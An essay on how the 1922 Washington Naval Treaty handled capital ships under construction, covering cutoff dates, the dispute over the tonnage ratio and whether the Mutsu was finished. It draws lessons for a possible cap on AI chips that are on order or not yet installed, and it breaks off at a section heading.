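# Unfinished warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and AI chips in the supply chain when a cap takes effect

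## Background: the battleship race of 1921 and the idea of a cap on AI chips

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, an arms-control agreement, on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships of the day, which comprised battleships and battlecruisers (a battlecruiser gave up some armour for speed). Three of the five signatories had new capital ships under construction or planned when the talks began, so the treaty had to settle what would happen to unfinished ships. A limit on AI chips would face the same problem, because at any time many chips are on order, in a factory, in transit or in a rack that has no power yet. Nobody has imposed such a limit, but the naval powers left a full record of how they applied theirs to each ship.

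### Three navies building at once

The race grew out of the First World War. In 1916 the United States adopted a building programme that aimed at parity with the Royal Navy, and by the end of the war Americans were talking about a fleet that would clearly surpass it. Japan was at work on its "eight-eight" fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain's newest capital ship was the *Hood*, a battlecruiser of 41,200 tons, and in 1921 the Admiralty planned four battlecruisers and four battleships to follow her. According to *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article by the historian Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Americans and Japanese continued their wartime programmes after the war, and Britain had to try to match them. The American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy, so neither had much reason to stop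 first.

None of the three countries wanted to pay for the race. Britain had outbuilt Germany before the war, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an essay on a naval history blog. Nakatani judges that the Royal Navy would have come third in a continued race. Japan had an economy about 18% the size of America's. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who also led the delegation to Washington, told his protesting officers that the nation's finances required a treaty. He also saw that a limit would bind the American fleet as well as his own, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States could have afforded the ships, but its voters and many of its politicians preferred to spend the money at home, and Senator William Borah of Idaho led a loud campaign for arms control.

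Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with an unexpectedly specific plan. The United States, Britain and Japan would scrap the capital ships they were building, start no more for ten years, and hold their total tonnage to a ratio of 10:10:6. The ships the United States would scrap included fifteen unfinished ones. Hughes told the delegates of the naval competition, "There is only one adequate way out and that is to end it now." The bargaining still took until February, mostly because Japan wanted a higher ratio and wanted to keep one particular battleship.

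### What the treaty limited

The treaty, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists ships by name for each party and separately sets total limits.

| Party | Capital ships retained by name | Tonnage of those ships | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
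| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The third and fourth columns differ for a reason that matters to anyone drafting a cap. Britain kept 580,450 tons against a limit of 525,000, and would still have had 558,950 after building two new ships and scrapping four old ones. This did not breach the treaty, because Article IV applied the limit to "replacement tonnage", meaning the fleet Britain could have once new ships had replaced worn-out ones. Lists of ships to keep, rather than the tonnage totals, determined what had to go in 1922. Under Article II, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship not on the lists, "built or building". The same article allowed the United States to finish two battleships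 under construction and Britain to build two new ones. Article IX let each power convert two ships it would otherwise have had to dispose of into aircraft carriers.

The treaty also imposed a building holiday. No party could begin a new capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, apart from the two British ships and some tonnage that France and Italy could start from 1927. After that, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion, with a new one of no more than 35,000 tons and with guns of no more than 16 inches. The 1930 London treaty extended the holiday by five years. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued for slow, continuous building instead, and according to Naval Gazing, the holiday did terrible damage to the private British firms that built battleships.

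The treaty set separate limits for aircraft carriers, as the table shows. (The National WWII Museum mistakenly counts carriers among the ships that the treaty didn't limit; Article VII limits them.) The treaty set no limits on submarines. It also didn't limit the total number or tonnage of cruisers, although no single cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons.

The treaty was to run until 31 December 1936, and after that until two years after any party gave notice. Japan's withdrawal ended it on the earliest possible date. By then Japan had cheated extensively on the tonnage of individual ships. Naval Gazing still considers the treaty a success because it stopped the race and cut spending on warships. That seems fair, at least for the 1920s.

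The five governments signed the treaty in February 1922, but it took effect only on 17 August 1923, when they had all deposited their ratifications. The drafters used an earlier date, the day Hughes spoke, for the holiday and for deciding which existing carriers counted as experimental. A cutoff date, the date on which an item's condition decides how an agreement treats it, can therefore be earlier than both signature and entry into force.

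### Measuring a ship, and measuring half of one

A limit in tons requires an agreed way to weigh a ship. Navies at the time used different conventions, and the obvious compromise was to count a fixed fraction of fuel and stores. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and so carried far more fuel than, say, an Italian ship that worked in the Mediterranean. A rule that counted fuel would have forced American designers to cut weight from guns and armour.

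The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, which was the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers). No ship ever went to sea in that condition, but the measure was good enough because everyone could calculate it. Ships already in service kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, and only ships completed later had to use the new measure. The ton was the British one of 2,240 pounds.

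By this definition a half-built ship has no standard displacement, because the measure applies only to a complete ship. The negotiators therefore had to judge unfinished ships by how far the work had got. Shipbuilding has three public milestones: keel laying, when assembly starts on the slipway; launch, when the hull first floats, usually with much of its armour and armament still to come; and completion, when the ship is ready for service. Between milestones, navies used a percentage of completion, the share of the work already done. The next two sections show how much argument such a percentage can cause.

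### What a cap on AI chips would count

The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, which are processors built to train AI models or to run them (called inference), together with their attached memory. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. A cap would limit the total accelerator capacity that a country or a company may hold, as the 1922 treaty limited battleship tonnage.

A plain count of chips would be a poor measure, since one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. Proposals therefore count chips in H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing performance of one Nvidia H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a score of 15,824, so a chip that scores 31,648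 counts as two. Like standard displacement, the unit leaves things out, including an accelerator's memory, which also affects what it can do. Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than speed, but they count it separately when they define a large cluster.

There are far more AI chips than there were warships for Hughes to deal with. The treaty named seventy ships to be retained. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Nobody will write a treaty that lists that many chips individually, so a chip cap would have to rely on registers and general rules, whereas the naval negotiators could argue about individual ships.

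People who propose limits on AI chips mostly fear that companies will build AI systems that humans cannot control, and think governments may one day need to slow or stop that work. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify doing so. Advocates of a cap focus on chips because so much else about AI is hard to control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte, so a government could delete a dangerous model and have no way to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. AI chips are expensive physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Their production also depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside them, and only the Dutch firm ASML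 makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Most of this is an argument for monitoring chips. The argument for having fewer of them rests on what arms-control writers call breakout, in which a country with a huge stock of accelerators abandons an agreement and trains a forbidden model before anyone can stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the existing chips and the factories were gone. They decided against eliminating both because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI systems, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to deal with breakout.

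A serious objection to any fixed cap is that the same chips keep getting more useful. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. A cap set in H100-equivalents would therefore loosen every year unless governments kept lowering it or also restricted research.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It would prohibit the largest training runs, place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, and track new chips from fabrication onwards. It would let existing chips stay in use, and would permit but not require a limit on how many new ones the world makes each year.

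So even this draft, which cites the 1922 treaty as a precedent, would not cap the stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found caps on chip production in only two, the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for large training runs. A cap on the total stock, which would be the closest counterpart to the naval treaty, does not appear in their catalogue of policies and is still hypothetical.

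### The debate in December 2026

No cap on AI chips is in force anywhere, and none looks imminent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, placed the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Since the summer, though, the companies building the most advanced systems have begun asking for limits of some sort.

In July more than 1,000 employees of those companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on the risks could keep up. Within days President Trump rejected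 a slowdown on the ground that America must stay ahead of China, as *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported on 14 September. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Two days later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress. The strongest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, so the provision might allow a cap on AI chips. Hashim and colleagues read it mainly as a power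 to forbid fully automated AI research, and most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

Nearly all of this concerns what companies do with their chips. The plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), for example, would limit the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share drops from 66% to 20%. The company would keep all its chips. A cap on the stock of chips needs a special provision for half-made ones, whereas a limit on use does not, since it applies to a chip whenever somebody switches it on.

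A cap on AI chips would probably need such a clause quickly. Barnett warns that states which expect a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand, and companies would have the same motive to order early and install fast. Factories would then be at their fullest on the cutoff date. Like the delegates in Washington, whoever writes the clause will have to decide which unfinished items count towards the limit, which of them their owners may finish, and what happens to the rest.

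## What was being built in November 1921 and when work stopped

The plan that Hughes presented on 12 November 1921 covered 26 unfinished capital ships and eight more that Japan had planned but not begun. The figures in Foreign Relations of the United States, sorted by stage, are as follows.

| Stage on 12 November 1921 | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2 battleships | none | 1 battleship (*Mutsu*) |
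| On the slipway | 7 battleships, 6 battlecruisers | none | 2 battleships (*Tosa*, *Kaga*), 2 battlecruisers (*Amagi*, *Akagi*) |
| No keel laid, but money spent or material assembled | none | 4 ships | 2 battlecruisers (*Atago*, *Takao*) |
| Planned only | none | none | 4 battleships, 4 battlecruisers |
| Tonnage when complete, leaving out ships only planned | 618,000 | 172,000 | 288,100 |

The American ships belonged to the 1916 programme, which had called for sixteen capital ships. The navy had finished one and was still building the other fifteen. Hughes told the delegates that the government had spent more than $330 million on the fifteen, and that some were from 60% to over 80% complete. *The Naval Ratio*, a cable report of 19 November 1921, said that the battleship *West Virginia* alone had taken $15 million so far and needed another $10 million to finish.

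Britain had less to lose in its shipyards. It had spent money on four ships averaging 43,000 tons, a little larger than the *Hood*, but had laid no keels. Hughes mostly asked Britain to give up older ships, totaling about 411,000 tons.

Japan's list is the most useful for a drafter because it has a ship at every stage. Japanese newspapers objected at once that one of the ships, the *Mutsu*, was already in service. The yards had assembled some material for the *Atago* and *Takao* but had not laid their keels, yet Hughes counted both as under construction and at their full size. He listed the eight later ships, of which only the *Kii* and *Owari* had names, under a separate heading as a programme to abandon, and noted that dropping them would stop no work in progress. Hughes therefore treated a ship as under construction once a yard had assembled material for it, well before the keel was laid.

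Hughes admitted that stopping would waste enormous sums, but he argued that finishing the ships would be worse, since rivals would build more to match them and the race would go on for as long as anyone could pay for it. The tonnages suggest a further reason to stop. The unfinished American ships would have come to 618,000 tons, while the ships that the treaty named for the United States to keep came to 500,650. If each navy had been allowed to finish the ships it had started, the American battle fleet would have more than doubled after the limits began, and the Japanese fleet would have nearly doubled.

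### A gentler rule for smaller ships

The same plan treated cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers differently. A navy could finish any of these ships if it had laid the keel by 11 November 1921. This kind of provision, called a savings clause, lets work already under way on a stated date finish under the old rules. A navy with too much tonnage in one of these classes on that date could also keep the excess until it began replacing old ships. The date was the day before the speech, so no navy could qualify more ships by laying keels after hearing the plan.

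Hughes did not explain why he was strict with battleships and lenient with everything else. It was probably mainly because his naval experts had advised that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a navy's strength, and that the smaller ships should be in reasonable proportion to it. The smaller ships were also less of a threat to the plan's totals. The plan set no limit on naval aircraft because a navy could easily adapt commercial ones.

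Little of this reached the treaty, which kept a total limit only for carriers. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the New Zealand delegate's report to his government, describes the dispute behind this. Britain wanted to abolish submarines. When the other powers refused, the British delegates said they could accept no limit on the cruisers and destroyers that hunted submarines. They said that during the war Britain had kept at least 3,000 vessels at work against a German force that averaged only nine or ten submarines off the British coast at a time.

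The treaty set no limit on total cruiser or submarine tonnage, so it needed no savings clause for unfinished ships of those types. For carriers, it moved the date from 11 to 12 November and replaced the right to finish with the more generous "experimental" status, which let a navy replace its existing carriers early.

The missing limits had an effect within a day or so of the signing. Admiral Okada, who ran Japan's naval construction bureau, told the Diet that orders to stop work on capital ships affected 27,000 men, but only temporarily. The navy would bring forward the auxiliary ships in its 1924 and 1925 programmes and start on them immediately, the Evening Post reported in *Japanese Navy* (1922). The treaty allowed this because it limited battleships but not the ships to which Japan moved its shipyard workers.

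### The ban on making parts

Hughes's plan would also have banned making parts for a replacement ship before a government had authorised the ship. The ban covered "fabricated parts of capital ships", including parts of hulls, engines and guns, and every party was to receive a list of such parts. The plan repeated the ban for cruisers, submarines and the other smaller classes.

The plan doesn't give a reason, but a plausible one is that a building holiday defined by keel laying prevents only the assembly of a ship. A navy could spend the ten years making turbines, armour and guns, lay a keel on the first permitted day, and have a battleship long before a rival that had waited. The two Japanese battlecruisers with material but no keels showed that yards did gather material before laying keels.

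The negotiators dropped the ban on parts. The signed treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains no rule on them. Article III forbids the construction of new capital ships but does not specify whether making a turbine for a future ship counts as construction, and the replacement rules depend on when a ship's keel is laid. The treaty did keep a requirement that each party tell the others when it authorised a replacement, laid the keel and completed the ship, along with the ship's tonnage and main dimensions.

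The omission is curious because the negotiators banned preparatory work elsewhere. Article XIV prohibited peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, apart from strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Perhaps the negotiators thought a parts ban would be impossible to check. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and although anyone near a shipyard could see a battleship on the slipway, a turbine inside a factory was much harder to spot. This is a guess, since the treaty gives no reason for the omission.

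Guns outlasted the ships they were meant for. The disposal rules required a navy to remove the guns from a condemned ship but allowed it to bring them ashore instead of destroying them. *Navy Program to Be Held Up*, a newspaper report published during the long wait for ratification, describes the US Navy handing the army more than sixty heavy guns intended for the seven battleships and four battlecruisers that the navy had stopped building. The army wanted them for coast defence, and some of the shells were going to Hawaii, where it had already installed several of the guns.

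### Three dates with different jobs

The date of the speech governed the building holiday and the existing carriers, but other duties depended on when the treaty was signed or took effect. The promise not to strengthen certain naval bases and fortifications in the Pacific was tied to the signing on 6 February 1922, because Article XIX preserved the position "at the time of the signing". The duty to dispose of ships began only when the treaty took effect, on 17 August 1923, and the scrapping deadlines ran from that day.

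Hughes had originally wanted the ten-year holiday to start at signature. Moving the start back to the date of his speech covered any keel a navy might have laid during the conference. It also meant that the holiday would end almost three months sooner, a small drawback of backdating any ban of fixed length.

The treaty was weak on unfinished ships because no article required anyone to stop work on them before it took effect. The United States could legally have kept building all fifteen of its unfinished ships until August 1923 and then scrapped them. Hughes had planned for a much shorter delay, with each navy reduced to its permitted list three months after the agreement.

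The delegates did notice that a government could sell its condemned ships abroad, instead of scrapping them, before the treaty took effect. Article XVIII would forbid a party to sell a warship to a foreign navy, but only once the treaty was in force. The conference papers collected by the U.S. Naval War College (1921) include a separate resolution on selling ships before ratification.

### Who stopped, and when

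Britain was the first to stop work. By 18 November 1921, six days after the speech, the Admiralty had halted work on three new warships on Clydeside, according to *Navy Building Stops*, a set of cable reports from London. The district had expected the ships to provide three years of work, worth £15 million. Beardmore ordered its Parkhead steelworks to close only days after relighting the furnaces, and the order immediately affected 3,000 men.

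The Admiralty apparently believed that it could resume building without delay if the plan fell through. Steelmakers in Sheffield doubted this, at least after a long halt. They said they needed constant practice to make good armour and guns, and that ten years without orders would leave the country seriously weakened when it wanted to build again.

The other two navies kept building for the moment. Japan launched the *Kaga* on 17 November and the Americans launched the *West Virginia* on 19 November, which the *Daily Express* in London thought an ironic reply to the British gesture. Neither country had yet promised to stop. Each launch moved a ship up a row in the table above, from the slipway to the water, but this gained nothing under Hughes's plan, which condemned launched and unlaunched ships alike. If he had offered to spare every ship afloat on the day of signature, both navies would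 have had three months to launch more hulls.

Reports differ slightly on when Japan stopped work. According to a dispatch of 24 January 1922 in the Taranaki Daily News (*At Washington*, 1922), builders had halted the *Kaga*, *Tosa*, *Atago* and *Takao* but were still working on the *Amagi* and *Akagi*, which the navy meant to turn into aircraft carriers. Two weeks later, the Evening Post printed a Reuter's telegram from Tokyo reporting that the government had ordered a stop to all work on four battleships and four battlecruisers. The February order may have made the earlier halt official and extended it. The number eight is still puzzling, because Hughes had listed only six Japanese ships besides the *Mutsu* for which even material existed. The eight must include some ships that the yards had hardly touched.

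The United States, which had proposed the halt, was the last to stop work. On 8 February 1922, two days after the signing, Navy Secretary Edwin Denby suspended work on fourteen ships on President Harding's instructions, "in anticipation of ratification" of the treaty. JFK+50's *In Anticipation of Naval Treaty Ratification* (2022), a blog post that draws on the *New York Tribune*, counts eight battleships and six battlecruisers among the fourteen. The fifteenth ship was presumably the *Colorado*, one of the two that the treaty allowed the United States to finish. Denby immediately ordered job cuts at the navy yards, as *Naval Reductions* reported from Washington on 9 February. The cuts affected the four yards with ships on the slipways, as well as the Boston and Charleston yards, which made armour plate.

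One of the fourteen was the battleship *Washington*, which was nearly 76% complete when work stopped, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. Work on her never resumed. It did resume on the *West Virginia*, although a congressional committee had found her only 60% complete. In March, Denby ordered the yard to finish her, the Evening Star reported in *America's Navy* (1922). The treaty allowed the Americans two ships of this class but did not specify which, so Denby chose, and he did not simply take the two nearest completion.

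### Eighteen months without a binding rule

Ratification then took far longer than planned. The US Senate gave its consent on 29 March 1922, and Japan ratified on 5 August. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* (Warren, 1922) reports nearly identical positions from the two governments, each ready to deposit its ratification as soon as the other signatories were ready too. By late November Britain was in the same position. France and Italy had no ships to scrap under the treaty, and so little reason to hurry. They had still not ratified, and Article XXIV required ratification by all five powers before the treaty could take effect.

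The halt still held, and money was a large part of the reason. Once a government expected to scrap a ship, every further month of work on her wasted money. In the first week, Admiral Kerr, a British officer, told a reporter that compensating the contractors was much cheaper than continuing to build ships that might be scrapped.

The big navies also made sure that they could start again. A British minister told the House of Commons on 22 February 1922 that the Admiralty would not lay down the four large ships unless a signatory failed to ratify, in which case "the whole matter would require reconsideration", according to Hansard (1922), the official record of debates. The US Navy likewise announced that it would preserve its suspended ships until the treaty's status was settled. It was removing equipment from them, but it ordered a careful survey of that work to prevent permanent damage, and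 it was liable for storage and for the space the idle hulls took up in private yards. A government tempted to resume building therefore had to expect the others to do the same, and the Americans and Japanese had hulls on which to resume work.

It helped that nobody could finish a battleship in secret and that each government took an interest in what the others were doing. According to the Press article *Naval Armaments* (1922), Hughes published a dispatch from the embassy in Tokyo in December 1922 which stated that Japan had suspended all work on the four capital ships under construction at the signing and had partly dismantled eleven ships. In London in late November, a member of Parliament asked an Admiralty minister whether the Americans were still working on their condemned ships, and the minister believed they were not.

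Finished ships caused strain because complying meant destroying them. Britain started early. By 29 November 1922, shipbreakers had taken away eight of its capital ships and the navy had disabled six more, with another two due by the end of December. The same minister conceded that no power had to dispose of anything until all five had ratified. He knew of no ships that the United States or Japan had scrapped, except perhaps obsolete ones they would have got rid of anyway. Viscount Curzon called this a very serious situation. The minister replied that Britain was right to "give a lead in good faith", but when another member asked him to promise that Britain would deal with no more ships until the others had done the same, he agreed immediately. Hansard (1922) also records that a Mr Pringle asked whether the scrapped ships had been useless anyway, and received no answer.

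All three navies stopped work in good faith before the law required it, because stopping was easy and a government could reverse it. But scrapping was permanent, and Britain was willing to do it alone for less than a year. *The Naval Treaty*, a collection of cables in the *Otago Witness* of July 1923, reports that Japan had also been holding back, delaying the dismantling of its ships because France had not ratified. This is compatible with the embassy's dispatch, because the eleven ships in it were only partly dismantled.

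A French refusal was the most likely way for the treaty to fail. It would have left all five powers without a legal obligation and, according to Britain, reopened the question of the four large ships. Even conditional approval was risky, because American officials feared that any French reservation would force the Senate, and probably the other parliaments, to consider the treaty again. One change had already led to others. Austen Chamberlain told the Commons on 16 May (Hansard, 1922) that Britain had accepted Hughes's original terms on condition that the other powers accepted them in full. When Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, the Americans insisted on finishing two battleships, and Britain then felt obliged to build two new ones.

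Still, a French refusal would probably not have restarted the race by itself. France was not building capital ships, and the three countries that had been racing all wanted to stop. By July 1923 officials in Washington were leaning towards a Japanese idea for a treaty among just those three if France refused. Renewed work in an American or Japanese yard would have been far more dangerous, because it would have removed the other navies' reason to keep their ships idle. No report from these months describes such work, except on ships that the treaty let a navy finish or convert.

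The French Senate approved the treaty on 12 July 1923 by 287 votes to 3. Five weeks later, representatives of the five powers met at the State Department to deposit their ratifications. According to *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps*, a newspaper account of the day, someone telephoned the Navy Department as the last man signed, and the orders to begin scrapping went out by wire immediately.

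## Counting part-built ships: the ratio dispute and the battleship Mutsu

Hughes wanted to freeze the three fleets in proportion to their existing strength, so the navies had to agree on how strong each of them was before they could agree to stop building. Finished battleships were easy to count. Most of the dispute was over ships still being built and the Japanese battleship Mutsu, which was either just finished or very nearly so.

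### Two ways to count a fleet

The American method gave a navy credit for work already done. Hughes told the opening session that existing strength had to include "the extent of construction already effected in the case of ships in process". Each unfinished ship therefore added her designed tonnage multiplied by her percentage of completion. *The Naval Ratio* explained to newspaper readers a week later that a ship that was 50% complete counted as half a ship of her size. The *Washington*, a battleship of 32,600 tons, was nearly 76% complete when work stopped, so she added about 24,800 tons to the American total.

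Japan's naval experts counted only finished ships, because in an emergency a navy has to fight with the ships it has. Their leader was Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, a different man from Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation. According to Nakatani's article in 1914-1918-online, the Japanese count gave a ratio of existing British, American and Japanese strength of 147 to 100 to 70.5.

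Naval officers from the three countries met in late November to check the calculations and found almost nothing wrong. On 5 December, Hughes described the result to the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, who was worried that the three powers might settle a principle that would later hurt France. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (U.S. State Department, 1921), Hughes recorded that there was "no important difference so far as figures were concerned". The officers disagreed only about whether to count ships under construction. This was a policy question, so they handed it back to Hughes, Katō Tomosaburō and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate.

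Hughes told Jusserand that the point was very important to the United States "for obvious reasons". One reason was that if only finished ships counted, the Royal Navy was almost 50% stronger than the American navy, which made the American claim to equality look weak. Counting part-built ships added a great deal to America's total but almost nothing to Britain's, because Britain had no ships on the slipways. Hughes therefore needed the method to justify parity with Britain as well as a lead over Japan. Britain could have sided with the Japanese experts and claimed superiority, but it accepted parity because it expected to come third in a naval building race.

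Unfinished ships counted toward the ratio, giving their owner a permanent advantage, even though they were then to be scrapped. The best argument for counting them is that the United States was giving them up. It had spent $330 million on them and could afford to finish them, whereas its rivals would have struggled to keep up. If the ratio had ignored these ships, the United States would have surrendered its lead and received nothing in return.

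The right method depends on what the ratio should measure. The Japanese method is better for measuring the force each navy could send to sea that week. If the ratio should reflect where each navy would end up without a treaty, even the American method counted unfinished ships too low, because it included only part of their eventual tonnage. Katō Kanji's counting rule is hard to reconcile with his fear that the United States could quickly turn its industrial wealth into fighting ships once a war began, since the half-built battleships were the part of that wealth closest to becoming a fleet. The historian Sadao Asada describes this fear in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994).

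### The same fleets under both rules

Hughes gave no percentages for individual ships, only a range for some of the American ones. A full calculation therefore needs some guesses, but his tonnages show how the two rules worked.

The finished ships that Hughes proposed to spare came to 500,650 tons for the United States and 299,700 tons for Japan, a ratio of almost exactly 10 to 6. Japan said the 33,800-ton battleship *Mutsu* was finished too. Adding it brings the Japanese fleet to 333,500 tons and the ratio to 10 to 6.7. Including the older battleships that both navies were going to scrap changes the ratio only slightly, to 10 to 6.8. Japan's experts calculated slightly more than 10 to 7, presumably because they grouped or weighed the ships differently.

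The American method adds the work done on unfinished ships. Three of the fifteen American ships, totaling 97,800 tons, belonged to the *West Virginia* class. Two of them were reportedly 60% and 76% complete, so 70% is a fair guess for the average of all three. The other twelve, totaling 520,200 tons, were much less advanced. John Maurer, in his chapter of the book, thinks seven of them would probably have passed 50% after another year, so an average of 25% for the twelve in November 1921 is plausible. The Americans put Japan's *Mutsu* at 98%. The other six Japanese ships, totaling 254,300 tons, ranged from the *Kaga*, which was days from launch, to two battlecruisers whose keels had not been laid. The table uses two possible averages for those six.

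| Method | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships only, with the *Mutsu* counted as finished | 500,650 | 333,500 | 10 to 6.7 |
| Part-built ships added, the six Japanese ships 10% complete | 699,200 | 358,300 | 10 to 5.1 |
| Part-built ships added, the six Japanese ships 30% complete | 699,200 | 409,100 | 10 to 5.9 |

In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a U.S. State Department telegram of November 1921, Hughes wrote that existing strength gave a ratio "nearer 10–5 than 10–6" and that the Americans had offered 10 to 6 "to be very liberal". On the assumptions above, he was right only if the six Japanese ships were less than about 20% complete on average, which may well have been true. But the ratio changes by almost a whole point depending on how complete those ships were, which only the Japanese navy could estimate with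 any confidence, and the American estimates matter just as much.

Hughes also told the ambassador that he had not chosen a ratio for Japan, but had taken existing strength as it stood. This was a strong negotiating position. He argued that if the delegates discussed what each country needed for its security, they would be back to competitive building, since every navy could give reasons for needing more. He was probably right about that. But Hughes had also chosen what counted as existing strength, and his choice suited the United States.

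### Why one point mattered so much

Both navies believed that the difference between a ratio of 10 to 6 and one of 10 to 7 could decide a war. Asada traces the Japanese demand for 70% to 1907. In 1920 Japan obtained a confidential American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. From this and other intelligence, the Japanese naval staff concluded that the American navy wanted at least a three-to-two superiority before sending its main fleet across the ocean to cut off Japan's trade.

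Three to two is the same as 10 to 6.7, so at 10 to 7 the American fleet would be slightly too weak for its own plan, and at 10 to 6 it would have strength to spare. The two navies had arrived at matching numbers, which meant that no ratio could make both of them feel safe. Katō Kanji thought the match was natural, since they had studied the same strategic problem with the same theories.

Katō Tomosaburō got around the problem by considering terms other than the ratio. A navy committee had resolved in July 1921 that Japan "absolutely requires" 70%, but he ignored it. On 23 November he cabled his government four options: hold out for 70%; ask for 65% and the *Mutsu*; accept 60% and keep the *Mutsu*; or accept the original American plan. Five days later, the government told him to try the first option and then the second. He could accept the third only if the powers also agreed to limit their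 fortifications in the Pacific. The government urged him not to accept the fourth.

He skipped the second option. On 1 December he spoke privately to Balfour and suggested that Japan might accept 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications. The conversation also appears in conference minutes later read out at a U.S. State Department meeting. The bargain became Article XIX. Katō Kanji tried to stop it by telegraphing his objections to the naval staff in Tokyo without the minister's knowledge, but the minister had already used his own private line to win the support of the government and of Admiral Tōgō, the navy's greatest hero.

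The naval history site Navy General Board dates the agreement on the ratio to before the end of November. That seems too early, because Hughes was still waiting for Japan's answer when he saw Jusserand on 5 December. Japan's acceptance arrived in the following days.

Maurer concludes that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, because the Americans and British could not build up the forward bases from which a larger fleet would have to operate. An American critic, in *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (Teaching American History, 1922), went further and called the quarrel over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim. This overstates the Japanese delegation's unity. Katō Kanji certainly cared about the ratio. He wept with anger on the day Japan accepted 60%, and the defence policy he helped write in 1923 treated war with the United States as inevitable.

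### Was the *Mutsu* finished?

The ratio did not settle whether the *Mutsu* counted as a finished ship. Japan had launched her on 31 May 1920 and commissioned her on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before Hughes spoke. Both dates come from *Imperial Japanese Navy Battleship Mutsu, c. 1925*, a page on the hobbyist history site Old Tokyo. Hughes still listed her for scrapping as a ship that Japan had only launched, along with hulls that needed years more work.

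Japan's formal case was good, since a navy commissions a ship when it formally takes her into service, but the Mutsu may not have been quite ready. *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* (Osprey Publishing) says she was "rushed to completion", and Maurer thinks Japan hurried the work to present the conference with an accomplished fact. In November, the admiral in charge of the Yokosuka naval arsenal described her as almost complete. A Japanese newspaper complained that she would have been complete two weeks before the conference if the dockyard workers had not gone on strike, which in effect conceded the American point that she was unfinished. She joined her battleship division only on 1 December.

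The same newspaper also reported that the American battleship *Maryland*, which Hughes had classed as finished, wasn't really complete either. The American plan couldn't settle these claims, because it used "completion" to fix a ship's age and replacement date but never defined the word. The *Mutsu* was finished if completion meant commissioning, but the Americans estimated that 2% of the work on her remained.

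Probably nobody cared about the unfinished 2% of the *Mutsu*. She carried 16-inch guns, had good armour and was faster than any American battleship. Without her, Japan would have lost half of its most modern ships. Hughes had designed his plan so that each of the three navies kept one recent capital ship: the *Maryland* for the United States, the *Hood* for Britain and the *Nagato*, the *Mutsu*'s sister, for Japan. Keeping the *Mutsu* would have given Japan two.

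### Three days in December

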